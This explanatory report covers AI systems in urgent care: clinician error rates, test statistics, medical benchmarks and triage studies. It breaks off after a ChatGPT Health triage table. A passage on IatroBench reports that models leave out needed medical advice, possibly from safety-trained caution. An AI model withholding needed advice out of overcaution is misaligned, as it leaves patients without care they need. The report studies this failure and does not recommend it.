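# AI diagnosis and prescribing in urgent care, and the clinical evidence needed before AI could replace clinicians

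## What an urgent care visit involves and how well clinicians perform

Urgent care is same-day or next-day outpatient care for problems that need attention soon but are not emergencies, such as a sore throat, a urinary infection or a new rash. In the United States, much of it takes place in walk-in centres. *Urgent Care Center and Retail Health Clinic Use* (Cohen and Briones, 2026), a brief from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes these as freestanding facilities for non-life-threatening illness and injury, most with a full-time licensed physician on site. Retail clinics in pharmacies and grocery stores treat simpler complaints, usually with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Many urgent care visits are for infections, and *Collaboration to harmonize antimicrobial registry measures (CHARM) database analysis of antibiotic prescribing* (2025) lists flu-like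 illness, colds and strep throat among the most frequent reasons for visits.

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do parts of this work. Many are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can converse and answer questions. Most of these AI systems advise a clinician or a patient, but pilots in Utah already allow some to renew or issue certain prescriptions without a doctor's visit, so replacing the clinician is already a practical question. Judging whether a system could do so safely first requires knowing what clinicians do during a visit and how often they make mistakes.

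### One visit, step by step

When a 30-year-old woman seeks care for two days of sore throat and fever, the first step is triage, deciding how soon and where she needs care. The person at the desk or on the phone looks for red flags, which are symptoms or risk factors that suggest a dangerous condition. Merck Manuals' *Sore Throat* lists four: stridor (a harsh noise on breathing) or other signs of respiratory distress, drooling, a muffled "hot potato" voice, and a visible bulge in the throat. These can indicate an abscess or a swelling that threatens the airway. Sending a drooling patient home with lozenges would be under-triage, rating a case as less urgent than it is. Sending this woman, who has no red flags, to an emergency department would be over-triage. Triage also makes the later examination safer, because pressing down the tongue to look at the throat can completely close the airway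 of a patient with a swollen epiglottis, the flap above the windpipe.

The clinician then takes her history, asking when the pain began, whether she has a cough or a runny nose, whether she lives with small children (close contact with someone who has strep is the most common risk factor for it), and whether she has ever reacted to a drug. She has no cough. The clinician then checks her temperature, her tonsils, the lymph nodes at the front of her neck, and perhaps her abdomen, since an enlarged spleen would suggest glandular fever.

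Clinicians combine these findings in the Centor score, which AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, set out in a one-page guide in September 2022. The score gives one point each for fever, swollen or coated tonsils, tender nodes at the front of the neck, and the absence of cough. A patient with 0 or 1 points needs neither a test nor antibiotics. A patient with 2 or 3 should have a rapid strep test, and antibiotics if it is positive. With 4 points, the clinician can treat at once, with or without a test. This woman has fever, tender nodes and no cough, so she scores 3 and gets a swab. She could have reported the fever and the absence of cough from home, but finding the tender nodes required a physical exam.

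The throat swab introduces most of the statistics used in studies of medical AI. Stewart, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid Antigen Group A Streptococcus Test to Diagnose Pharyngitis*, pooled studies that checked rapid tests against throat cultures. For the most widely studied type of test, the better studies in adults included 1,216 patients.

- The reference standard is whatever a study treats as the correct answer. Here it is the culture.
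- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test detects. It was 91%, so of 100 adults with strep the test finds 91 and misses 9.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears. It was 93%, so of 100 adults without strep, 7 get a false positive.
- A confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data, given how many patients the researchers studied. For the sensitivity, the 95% interval ran from 87% to 94%.

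The interval accounts only for chance. Sensitivity ranged much more widely, from 44% to 100%, across all 59 studies, which covered every type of test and both children and adults. A clinic that adopts the test cannot be sure where in that range its own results will fall.

Even when a test is accurate, many of its positive results can be false if the condition is uncommon. According to CDC, group A strep, the bacterium behind strep throat, causes 5% to 15% of adult sore throats. If 1,000 adults with sore throats are tested and 100 of them have strep, the test finds 91 of those cases but also comes up positive in 63 of the 900 adults without strep, so only 59% of the positives are correct. In the adult studies that Stewart and colleagues pooled, about 21% of patients had strep, and at that rate 78% of positives would be correct. This is why clinicians use the score before swabbing, so that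 they test the patients in whom a positive result is more likely to be correct. The same arithmetic applies to any AI system that flags a rare disease.

The clinician has a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. A virus was at the top, with strep and glandular fever below it, but the strep test comes back positive and strep moves up. The treatment is penicillin or amoxicillin, for example 500 mg of penicillin V twice a day for ten days. If she had reported an immediate allergic reaction to penicillin, the obvious substitute, cephalexin, would also be wrong for her, and some strep strains resist the remaining choices, such as clindamycin and azithromycin. No one has yet reported a strep strain resistant to penicillin.

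The clinician finishes by telling her when to return. Fever and pain should ease within one to three days of starting the drug. She should come back if the pain gets worse, the fever lasts or her neck swells, because these may mean an abscess. This advice takes a minute to give and is the only protection for the 9 patients in the 1,000 whose strep the test missed.

Guidance conflicts even for simple cases like this one. If her tonsils had also been swollen, she would have scored 4, and AHRQ's guide would allow antibiotics without a test, whereas CDC tells clinicians to confirm strep with a rapid test or a culture. An AI system that prescribed without testing would follow AHRQ's guidance but not CDC's.

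### The kinds of system, and how much they take over

Consumer chatbots are general-purpose LLMs that anyone can ask about symptoms such as a sore throat. Usually no clinician is involved and the chatbot has no access to the medical record, so the patient supplies the information and decides what to do with the answer.

Structured intake models question the patient before the visit and pass a summary, often with suggestions, to the clinician. Researchers studied one such program over 461 virtual urgent care visits at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. The program's recommendations matched the physician's final decision in 56.8% of cases, according to *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* (2025), a digest from UCSF CODEX, a University of California programme on diagnosis. This agreement, called concordance, does not show that either the program or the physician was right.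 The program's developer paid for the study.

Conversational agents conduct the interview themselves, choosing each question based on the previous answer. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted by text with Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. AMIE took the history, summarised it for the patient to correct, and then offered possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the clinician who saw the patient made all the decisions.

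Decision support inside the medical record is the least visible kind. It may warn of an allergy as the clinician types an order, or show the Centor score when someone enters "sore throat".

Researchers often test all of these on vignettes, written patient cases; the woman described above would make one. But how much harm a mistake can do depends less on the kind of system than on what happens to its output. There are four degrees of takeover:

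1. The system advises. It suggests a strep test, and the clinician orders one or doesn't. This is decision support in the strict sense.
2. The system drafts and a clinician approves. The amoxicillin prescription is ready, and nothing reaches the pharmacy until a clinician signs it.
3. The system acts and a clinician reviews afterwards. The patient may have taken several doses before anyone notices the allergy.
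4. The system acts and clinicians check only a sample. For most patients no clinician ever looks.

In the last two, the system is autonomous, meaning that its decision takes effect without a clinician approving that case. It can still escalate (pass a case to a human), for instance when a patient types that she cannot swallow her own saliva. Checking only a sample of cases can easily miss rare errors. If a system writes 1,000 prescriptions, 10 of them wrong, and clinicians check a random 50, they have about a 60% chance of seeing none of the 10.

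### How often clinicians get it wrong

Nobody seems to have measured diagnostic error well in urgent care centres, so the baseline has to come from the closest settings, general practice and emergency departments.

The best evidence from general practice is a review of records by Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021), *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*. Pairs of trained general practitioners read the notes of 2,057 adult consultations in 21 English practices, following most patients' notes for at least nine months afterwards. They looked for missed opportunities, where the evidence available at the time would have allowed a correct or earlier diagnosis. They agreed on 89, or 4.3% of consultations (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 5.2%), and rated 37% of those as causing moderate to severe avoidable harm. The 89 make up 7.4% of the 1,199 consultations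 in which at least one reviewer saw a new diagnosis. This is the fairer figure to compare with results from an AI system tested only on new problems, because many consultations involve no new diagnosis.

The reviewers often disagreed. Working separately, they flagged 207 consultations between them, but both flagged only 35 of these (16.9%). They agreed on the 89 after discussing the cases. Any study that counts an AI system's errors by having doctors review charts will have a similarly uncertain reference standard. Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues also cite the familiar US estimate that diagnostic error in outpatient care affects about 5% of adults a year, some 12 million people. That estimate counts people, while the English study counts consultations, so the similarity of the two percentages is partly coincidence.

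Emergency department figures are more contested. A US government review from December 2022 estimated that about 1 in 18 patients is misdiagnosed and about 1 in 350 suffers permanent disability or death as a result. Nine emergency medicine organisations objected in a joint letter, according to the medical news outlet MDedge. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* (2026) traces the criticism to the review's reliance on only three primary studies for its most important estimates, which is a reasonable objection.

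In *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025) used insurance claims to look for possible missed diagnoses before 302,837 hospital admissions of older Americans for ten dangerous conditions, including stroke, heart attack and meningitis. In 4.5% of these admissions, an emergency department had sent the patient home in the previous nine days. Some of those visits would have been for unrelated reasons, and subtracting the usual rate of such visits left 3.2%. Spinal abscess was far above the average, at 15.6%. These are shares of admissions for serious disease, so they cannot be compared directly with the 1-in-18 figure, which is a share of all patients. Claims also do not show whether the first doctor made a mistake, and the count excludes patients who went home and died there.

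Urgent care clinicians often prescribe antibiotics for respiratory illnesses that do not need them. In 2014, 45.7% of patients who went to urgent care centres with such illnesses were prescribed antibiotics, compared with 24.6% in emergency departments and 17% in medical offices, according to *Study spotlights inappropriate prescribing in urgent care* (2018) from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

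Later figures are lower, but they don't all count the same thing. Researchers usually sort diagnosis codes into three tiers, for which antibiotics are almost always, sometimes or almost never indicated (Li, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025, *Appropriateness of Antibiotic Prescribing in Urgent Care Centers in Chicago, 2019-2022*). *Adaptation and validation of an antibiotic prescribing, peer comparison metric* reports that clinicians in seven walk-in clinics prescribed antibiotics at 12.8% of respiratory visits in the "almost never" tier between 2018 and 2022, less than a third of the 45.7% on roughly the same measure. In New York City, *Inappropriate antibiotic prescribing for acute respiratory illnesses in outpatient settings* (2026) found an inappropriate prescription at 8.4% of urgent care visits for acute respiratory illness from 2019 to 2022, compared with 6.6% in offices. Across all settings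 there, the share ranged from 1.4% of visits for asthma or allergy to 25.5% for bronchitis and bronchiolitis, so the average depends heavily on which illnesses a study counts. The University of Michigan's *Inappropriate prescriptions for antibiotics, glucocorticoids and opioids common at urgent cares*, a summary of a 2025 analysis of 22.4 million visits, cites an earlier estimate of 16% of urgent care visits, compared with 6% in offices and 5% in emergency departments.

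These figures are shares of visits, though people often quote them as the share of antibiotic prescriptions that were unnecessary. They also depend on accurate diagnosis codes. A clinician who has decided to prescribe can record "sinusitis" where a colleague would write "cold", which moves the prescription up a tier, so the true rate may be higher. Even so, urgent care does worse than doctors' offices in every comparison. The Michigan researchers attribute the trend to clinicians' knowledge, patient demand and a lack of decision support.

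### What to compare an AI system with

AI is best compared with the clinicians who would otherwise have seen the same patients, working as they normally do, with their usual access to records and swabs. No system or clinician meets a standard of perfect practice, and a panel of specialists with unlimited time is also too demanding a comparison. Testing AI against doctors who can only type into a chat window sets too low a standard, because most doctors don't work that way.

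Matching clinicians' overall error rate would not be enough to show that an AI system could safely replace them. The system could write far fewer needless antibiotic prescriptions than the average urgent care clinician and still miss more abscesses, and one missed abscess may do more harm than many needless courses of amoxicillin. The comparison therefore has to measure dangerous misses separately. The usual design is a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment or provider is worse than the existing one by more than a margin fixed in advance. If clinicians miss 4% of diagnoses and the margin is one percentage point, the trial has to rule out a miss rate above 5% for the system.

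A system that does somewhat worse than a clinician may still help patients who would otherwise see nobody, though, and Brodeur and colleagues describe a worsening shortage of primary care doctors in virtually every country. In an invented example, clinicians catch 90 of every 100 dangerous cases, the system catches 80, and staying at home catches none. For every 100 patients with dangerous conditions, using the system catches 80 more cases if they would have stayed at home and 10 fewer if they would have seen a clinician. The system therefore does good overall unless it diverts more than eight such patients from clinicians for every new one it reaches. In practice the margin is narrower, because some people who stay at home get worse and go to hospital in time, and a wrongly reassuring answer could keep them from going.

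Researchers have to measure which group a system would mostly serve. The AMIE study could not do that because its patients already belonged to the clinic, had an appointment booked, spoke English as their main language and owned a computer.

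## What medical benchmarks measure and what they leave out

Most published evidence on medical AI comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Benchmarks are cheap to run, researchers can test dozens of systems on the same cases, and wrong answers harm nobody. But every benchmark gives the system some information that a clinician would have to find out, and an exam question gives far more than a simulated visit does. Scores are also much lower on the more realistic tests, partly because those tests are scored more strictly.

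### One sore throat, tested two ways

The case of the 30-year-old woman with the sore throat would make a good exam question. In an invented version, she has had a sore throat and fever for two days, with no cough, no trouble breathing or swallowing, and no drug allergies. Her temperature is 38.6 °C, the nodes at the front of her neck are tender, and her tonsils and spleen are normal. The options for the best next step are (A) amoxicillin now, (B) a rapid strep test, (C) a CT scan of the neck, (D) steroid tablets or (E) rest and fluids without a test. The answer is B, because her Centor score is 3.

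In an open conversation, she types "my throat is killing me and I work tomorrow, can I get antibiotics?" The exam question contained all of the following, and her message contains none of it:

- Her age, and how long she has been ill.
- The fever. She may feel hot but own no thermometer.
- The missing cough. People seldom mention symptoms they don't have.
- The absence of red flags such as drooling or a muffled voice, which she won't mention either.
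- Whether she has ever reacted to penicillin.
- The state of her neck, tonsils and spleen, which she can't reliably examine herself.
- The five options, and the assurance that exactly one of them is right.

Answering a multiple-choice question correctly shows that a system can apply a rule to findings someone else collected. In a conversation with a patient, the system has to ask for most of those findings. If it doesn't ask about allergies, it can make the right diagnosis and still prescribe a drug that harms the patient.

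### Exam questions

MedQA, the best-known set of exam questions, draws on the US medical licensing exam. *MedFuzz* (2024) describes a typical item as a patient's story followed by a list from which the test-taker chooses an interpretation, diagnosis or treatment. The system returns a letter, and its score is the percentage of questions it gets right.

Leading models' scores on tests of medical knowledge have little room left to rise. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four 2025 models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4) scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. In *InclusionMed* (2026), the InclusionMed Collaboration ran eight benchmarks on each of eight models, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra down to much smaller ones. The collaboration dropped three tests of medical knowledge because the top three models had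 each scored at least 85 out of 100.

Multiple-choice questions also give away part of the answer. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models beat the baseline in 11 of 12 tests when they saw the options without the question. In the sore-throat item, for example, the CT scan and the steroids look wrong even before reading the case.

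Several groups have therefore altered the questions. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 68 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". In the sore-throat question, this would remove the strep test, and the system would have to reject the other four options. All six models did worse. Accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 96% to 79% for o3-mini, both reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The other four models fell much further, including GPT-4o, from 85% to 49%, and Llama 3.3 70B, from 81% to 43%.

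Those models are now old. Lasik and colleagues tested 21 models, many of them newer, on altered Polish medical exams. Some questions had "none of the answers is correct" as the right choice, some required the model to name every correct statement, and some had no options. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, saw its score fall 28.4 percentage points on the English versions and 31 on the Polish ones.

Bedi and colleagues take such drops as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. That is a fair reading of GPT-4o's result, but it probably overstates the case. Questions that give no credit for finding only three of four correct statements are harder for anyone, and Bedi and colleagues did not test doctors on their altered questions, so their study does not show how much doctors' scores would drop. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, whose scores would probably drop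 less, since the reasoning models' scores dropped least.

Misleading remarks are a more realistic way to disrupt a model's answers. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that when follow-up challenges to models' MedQA answers added misleading context, accuracy fell by 6% to 13.5% more on questions about patient care than on questions about basic science. A patient can unintentionally add such context by mentioning that her neighbour is sure it's glandular fever.

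### Free-text answers and who marks them

A more realistic test has no multiple-choice options. In OpenAI's HealthBench, the system receives a conversation about health and writes the next reply. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what a good reply should include or avoid, and the score reflects how many of those points the reply meets.

HealthBench is no longer useful for ranking models. *InclusionMed* used it to test eight models that differ widely in size and ability, and their scores had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points. HealthBench's successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases built on questions from clinicians and still separates models. Among the ten models that ranked highest overall, the median score was 59.1 out of 100 for assessment and diagnosis and 53.0 for planning and carrying out treatment. GPT-6 Astra scored highest on both, with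 67.7 and 63.3. The ten models did best at communicating with patients, with a median of 69.1.

Of the eight kinds of rubric item, those on gathering and clarifying information had the lowest pass rate for seven of the ten models. This weakness matters more for urgent care, because the sore-throat conversation depends on that skill. HealthBench Professional tests it only lightly, because the person asking is a clinician who has usually worked out what is relevant.

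Free-text answers also have to be graded, and when there are thousands of them, the judge is usually another LLM. Lasik and colleagues compared their LLM judge with medical experts using kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa was 0.92 among the experts, after one outlier was removed, and 0.65 between the experts and the LLM. The LLM relied on how closely an answer's wording overlapped with the reference answer and often missed errors of context. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which different LLM judges barely agreed on absolute scores, although each was consistent with itself. Comparing two models under the same judge is therefore more informative than looking at one model's score.

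Human marking costs more, but it makes direct comparison with clinicians easier. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, used 507 vignettes in which Kenyan nurses described patients and asked for advice. Five LLMs and 51 doctors answered, and six family physicians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. The LLMs scored higher in 9 of 11 areas. For avoiding critical omissions, the doctors averaged 2.58 out of 5 and the models between 4.16 and 4.68. The models were from 2025, so current ones would presumably do at least as well.

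More than half of the doctors had under a year's experience, though, and they wrote their answers by hand in a workshop. They also had no patient to question. The nurse had already decided what to report, which spared both the doctors and the AI much of the work.

### Counting the advice that is missing

An exam scores a wrong answer as zero whether the mistake would kill a patient or only waste their time. Researchers at Stanford and Harvard built the NOHARM benchmark to measure how much harm different mistakes could cause (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025, *First, do NOHARM*). They started with 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and changed details to keep the patients anonymous. For each case they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated every action on a scale from 1 (severe harm if the doctor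 does it) to 9 (severe harm if the doctor leaves it out).

The system reads the case and writes a plan, and an LLM checks the plan against the list. Recommending a harmful action is an error of commission, and leaving out a needed one is an error of omission. In the researchers' simplified example of a urinary infection, the right actions include a urine test, a first-line antibiotic and advice on when to come back, while opioids and a trip to the emergency department would be harmful. A plan with the correct antibiotic but no return advice would lose marks, even though its choice of drug would earn full marks on an exam question.

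The researchers have since extended the study to 2026 models. Across 20 LLMs and 4 clinical AI tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any system's. The clinical tools, which look up medical sources before they answer, had the lowest rates of potential severe harm. The LLM that graded the answers agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78).

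Models still make commission errors. In one case, a patient with melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of her cancer drug. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, suggested giving the next dose with precautions, while the newer GPT-5.5 cancelled it and referred her urgently to an allergist. This is an example of the mistakes the scale is meant to catch, though a single case doesn't establish a trend.

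Wu and colleagues also rewrote each case ten times, changing details that specialists agreed should not affect the advice. Every model scored worse on the rewritten cases, though the clinical tools' scores fell less than the general LLMs' did. This is stronger evidence of fragility than results from altered exam questions, because the changes did not make the task harder.

The harm rates assume that someone follows the plan exactly, and the marker often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add automatically. The cases had also stumped a generalist, so the rates for sore throats could be quite different. A physician-led evaluation cited in *No-Harm-Jury* used more typical questions, asked by real patients, and found unsafe answers in 5% to 13% of chatbot replies.

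Models may omit so much because developers train them to be cautious. *IatroBench* (2026) tested six models under an analysis plan registered in advance and found omission harm in all of them. GPT-5.2, one of the two models the researchers had ranked as most heavily safety-trained, averaged 0.09 for commission harm and 1.13 for omission harm, though its omission result was not statistically significant in the registered analysis. But caution can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked lower on safety training, had the worst omission score, at 2.28.

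### Simulated patients

In the tests described so far, the system receives all the facts at once. Other tests use a simulated patient, usually another LLM working from a script, that reveals facts only when the system asks for them.

The value of follow-up questions depends on how much the patient's first message reveals. In *Doctorina MedBench*, Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues (2026) compared their company's system, Doctorina, with GPT-5 under a basic prompt on 254 invented cases. GPT-5 mostly answered at once, averaging 0.66 exchanges per case, and still got 86.6% of the diagnoses right. Doctorina averaged nearly 12 exchanges and got 91.3% right. The opening messages must therefore have contained most of the information needed for diagnosis, which real patients' opening messages often don't. The gap was wider for treatment, where Doctorina scored 54.5% and GPT-5 scored 37.6%. This makes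 sense because treatment depends on allergies, other drugs and other illnesses. The company says the results do not show readiness for real use.

*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with 996 simulated online consultations drawn from journal case reports, teaching cases for medical students and real Chinese teleconsultations. The researchers work at Ant Group, a Chinese company that runs a health assistant called AQ. After seeing an opening message, the system can question the patient, open earlier test reports, ask for a self-examination, order tests and drugs, refer the patient and schedule follow-up. The patient also raises worries during the consultation, and the system must finish with a clinical note.

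LLM judges compare the resulting plan with a reference that other models drafted and physicians revised. The plan must be acceptable on every part that applies to the case: diagnosis, tests, medications, procedures, triage and referral, and follow-up. Separate checks cover the quality of the conversation and the use of the ordering and note-writing tools. A consultation passes only if the plan, conversation and tool use all pass. The table gives each model's percentage pass rate on the 579 cases planned for public release, using its best-scoring setting.

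| Model | Diagnosis | Tests | Medications | Triage and referral | Follow-up | All clinical decisions | Whole consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 60 | 43 | 86 | 52 | 30.2 | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77 | 78 | 50 | 82 | 63 | 33.5 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67 | 69 | 42 | 88 | 50 | 31.2 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 80 | 73 | 50 | 81 | 57 | 38.1 | 19.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79 | 81 | 46 | 85 | 60 | 41.7 | 4.0 |
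| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 72 | 81 | 47 | 93 | 74 | 43.1 | 0.4 |

Every model in the study scored lowest on medications, and none got all the clinical decisions right in more than 43.2% of consultations.

Newer models score better overall, but mostly because they format their notes correctly more often. Between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the pass rate for whole consultations rose from 4.0% to 21.1%, while the pass rate for clinical decisions fell from 41.7% to 33.5%. The older model failed whole consultations largely because only 17% of its notes followed the required format, compared with 86% of the newer model's. A hospital could fix badly formatted notes with ordinary software, so the clinical-decision rate matters more for patients than the whole-consultation rate.

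Models that asked more questions and wrote longer replies tended to make better clinical decisions, but also more incorrect statements. Qwen3.8-Max's clinical decisions passed in 41.6% of consultations, but in 8.8% it made a statement that the judges rated as moderately misleading or potentially harmful. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote less than half as much, did so in 0.2%. Zhu and colleagues point out that this is a correlation across models, and that longer replies contain more claims that could be wrong.

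The 23.4% at the top of the table has no doctor's score beside it, and some of the source cases were published in journals because they were difficult or unusual. The figure doesn't show how often GPT-6 Astra would mishandle a sore throat. The simulation is also easier than practice in some ways. The patient is a single LLM that is supposed to stick to its script, whereas real people misremember and leave things out. An Oxford study found that members of the public using chatbots did much worse than the chatbots did alone. The simulated ordering system also doesn't check for allergies or drug interactions, so these mistakes have to be caught in the scoring.

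### Real records, replayed

The most realistic tests that don't involve real patients have the system work in a copy of a medical record. PhysicianBench has 100 such cases across 21 specialties. The system receives a physician's instruction about a patient, looks up what it needs in the record, places the orders and writes the documentation. Software then checks the record, an LLM marks the reasoning, and the system passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint. *InclusionMed* ran the benchmark and reports that Claude Fable 5.1 passed 62% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 61% and Gemini 4 Argon 59%. GPT-6 Astra, the leader on TeleMedBench, passed 46%. Models most often failed the checkpoints for carrying out an action, such as placing an order, where the median failure rate was 17.4%.

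In benchmarks built on patient records, the system has to find the facts, but other clinicians have already taken the history, examined the patient and decided what to write down. A physician has also defined the task. Zhu and colleagues describe emergency-department versions in which the system can request tests and receive the recorded results, but only for tests that someone ordered at the time. If the original doctor never swabbed the throat, a system that rightly requests a swab gets no result. A walk-in centre may also have no record at all for a new patient.

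### Whether knowledge is still the obstacle

People who are optimistic about medical AI argue that these scores, taken together, establish that the systems know enough medicine. The evidence for that is strong. Exam scores are near the ceiling, and the Kenyan comparison favoured the models by a wide margin. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test in which physicians with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, answered representative health conversations. A second panel of physicians rated the replies of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free ChatGPT users get, above those the first group wrote, and found that it missed fewer red flags. OpenAI was testing its own product, but independent work has found similar results. In the NOHARM study, 101 US physicians wrote plans for the same cases as the AI systems, and many of the systems working alone outscored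 even the physicians who had an AI assistant.

When GPT-6 Astra fails a TeleMedBench consultation, it has usually left out a test, chosen a drug or dose that the reviewers did not accept, or planned the follow-up badly. It has almost never told the patient something seriously false. More medical knowledge or a higher exam score would not obviously prevent these failures.

The benchmarks with the most impressive results measure the part of the job that is no longer difficult for AI. Few benchmarks test the parts that are still difficult, which are getting the facts from a patient, settling on a complete plan and carrying it out. *InclusionMed* collected 388 medical benchmarks, of which 79 involved more than one round of interaction. None of the five it kept for its index was designed mainly to test help for patients and the public.

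## Triage: deciding how urgent a case is

A chatbot does a version of triage whenever someone asks whether a symptom can wait. The inputs are the patient's age, the symptoms, how long they have lasted, whether they are getting worse, any other illnesses and drugs, and, if someone can take them, measurements such as temperature, pulse and oxygen level. The answer is usually one of four:

- stay at home and watch the symptoms
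- see a doctor in the next few weeks
- see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- go to the emergency department now

Telephone nurses judge urgency with less information than a clinic has. They start from a brief intake note and work through the questions in a written guideline for the patient's complaint (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026, *ALLMTS*).

The two kinds of error differ greatly in the harm they do. Sending the woman with strep throat to an emergency department wastes her evening and leaves her with a large bill, while telling a patient with a swollen epiglottis to rest at home could kill him. A sensible triage system therefore accepts many false alarms for each emergency it catches, but only up to a point. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) reports that US emergency department visits rose from about 146 million in 2016 to 155 million in 2022, and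 that studies link crowding to higher mortality. Needless referrals add to that crowding, and people whom a chatbot has repeatedly sent to hospital for no reason may ignore its later advice.

### Why rare emergencies are hard to triage

Suppose 10,000 people contact an urgent care service and 100 of them have an emergency. A system with 95% sensitivity finds 95 of the 100 and misses 5. If its specificity is 90%, it also sends 10% of the other 9,900 people, or 990, to the emergency department. Only 95 of the 1,085 people it sends, about 1 in 11, need to be there. The table shows how these results change with sensitivity and specificity.

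| Sensitivity | Specificity | Emergencies missed | Others sent to emergency department | Share of those sent who have an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 5 | 990 | 9% |
| 99% | 90% | 1 | 990 | 9% |
| 80% | 90% | 20 | 990 | 7% |
| 95% | 99% | 5 | 99 | 49% |
| 99% | 80% | 1 | 1,980 | 5% |

Raising sensitivity from 95% to 99% catches four more emergencies and, in the second row, does so without any more unnecessary referrals. But the easy way to catch more emergencies is to refer more readily, which lowers specificity. In the last row, the system catches the same four extra emergencies but sends 990 more people to hospital without need, about 250 for each emergency. That may be worthwhile for meningitis, but an already full emergency department may not be able to take the extra patients.

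The misses are also hard to notice. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the system tells 8,930 people that they don't need the emergency department and is wrong about 20 of them, or roughly 1 in 450. Nearly all of these people will find that the advice was right, even though the system missed a fifth of the emergencies.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a system that sent none of the 10,000 callers to the emergency department would be right 99% of the time. Test sets usually have a very different mix of cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six LLMs were right 89% of the time, but half of the 50 vignettes were emergencies. Always answering "emergency department" would have scored 50% on that test and 1% on the 10,000 callers.

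### Symptom checkers and human triage

Before chatbots, people used symptom checkers such as WebMD's, which suggest possible conditions and a level of care based on a user's symptoms. Researchers have tested them with vignettes since at least 2015. In evaluations cited by Heerschap and colleagues, a dedicated symptom checker's advice matched the reference standard in 63% of cases and agreed with clinicians' decisions for 62% of emergency department patients.

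*Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* compared the two symptom checkers with early versions of ChatGPT on 37 emergency department patients, using physicians' judgment as the reference. The share of unsafe advice was 14% for Ada, 19% for WebMD, 22% for ChatGPT 4.0 and 41% for ChatGPT 3.5. With so few patients, only the gap between Ada and ChatGPT 3.5 is convincing.

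The natural human comparison for a triage chatbot is a telephone nurse, but the tests described below did not include any, so the nearest substitute is how often clinicians agree with one another. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, had 50 clinicians rate psychiatric vignettes on a four-level scale, with five to eight ratings for each case. Two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level 63% of the time. Clinicians may agree more often on physical complaints, but a system that matches the reference answer in 70% of cases is not necessarily worse than a clinician.

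### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026, and a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which became the most widely reported finding on AI triage. The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 clinical areas, each with one version that gave only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses, varying the patient's race and sex, whether someone else had commented on the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to getting care, such as no insurance.

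Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the correct urgency level for each vignette. They accepted either of two neighbouring levels in half of the vignettes and only one level in the rest. Among the vignettes with only one correct level, ChatGPT Health did worst on the most and least urgent.

| Correct answer | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
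| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | n/a | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | n/a |

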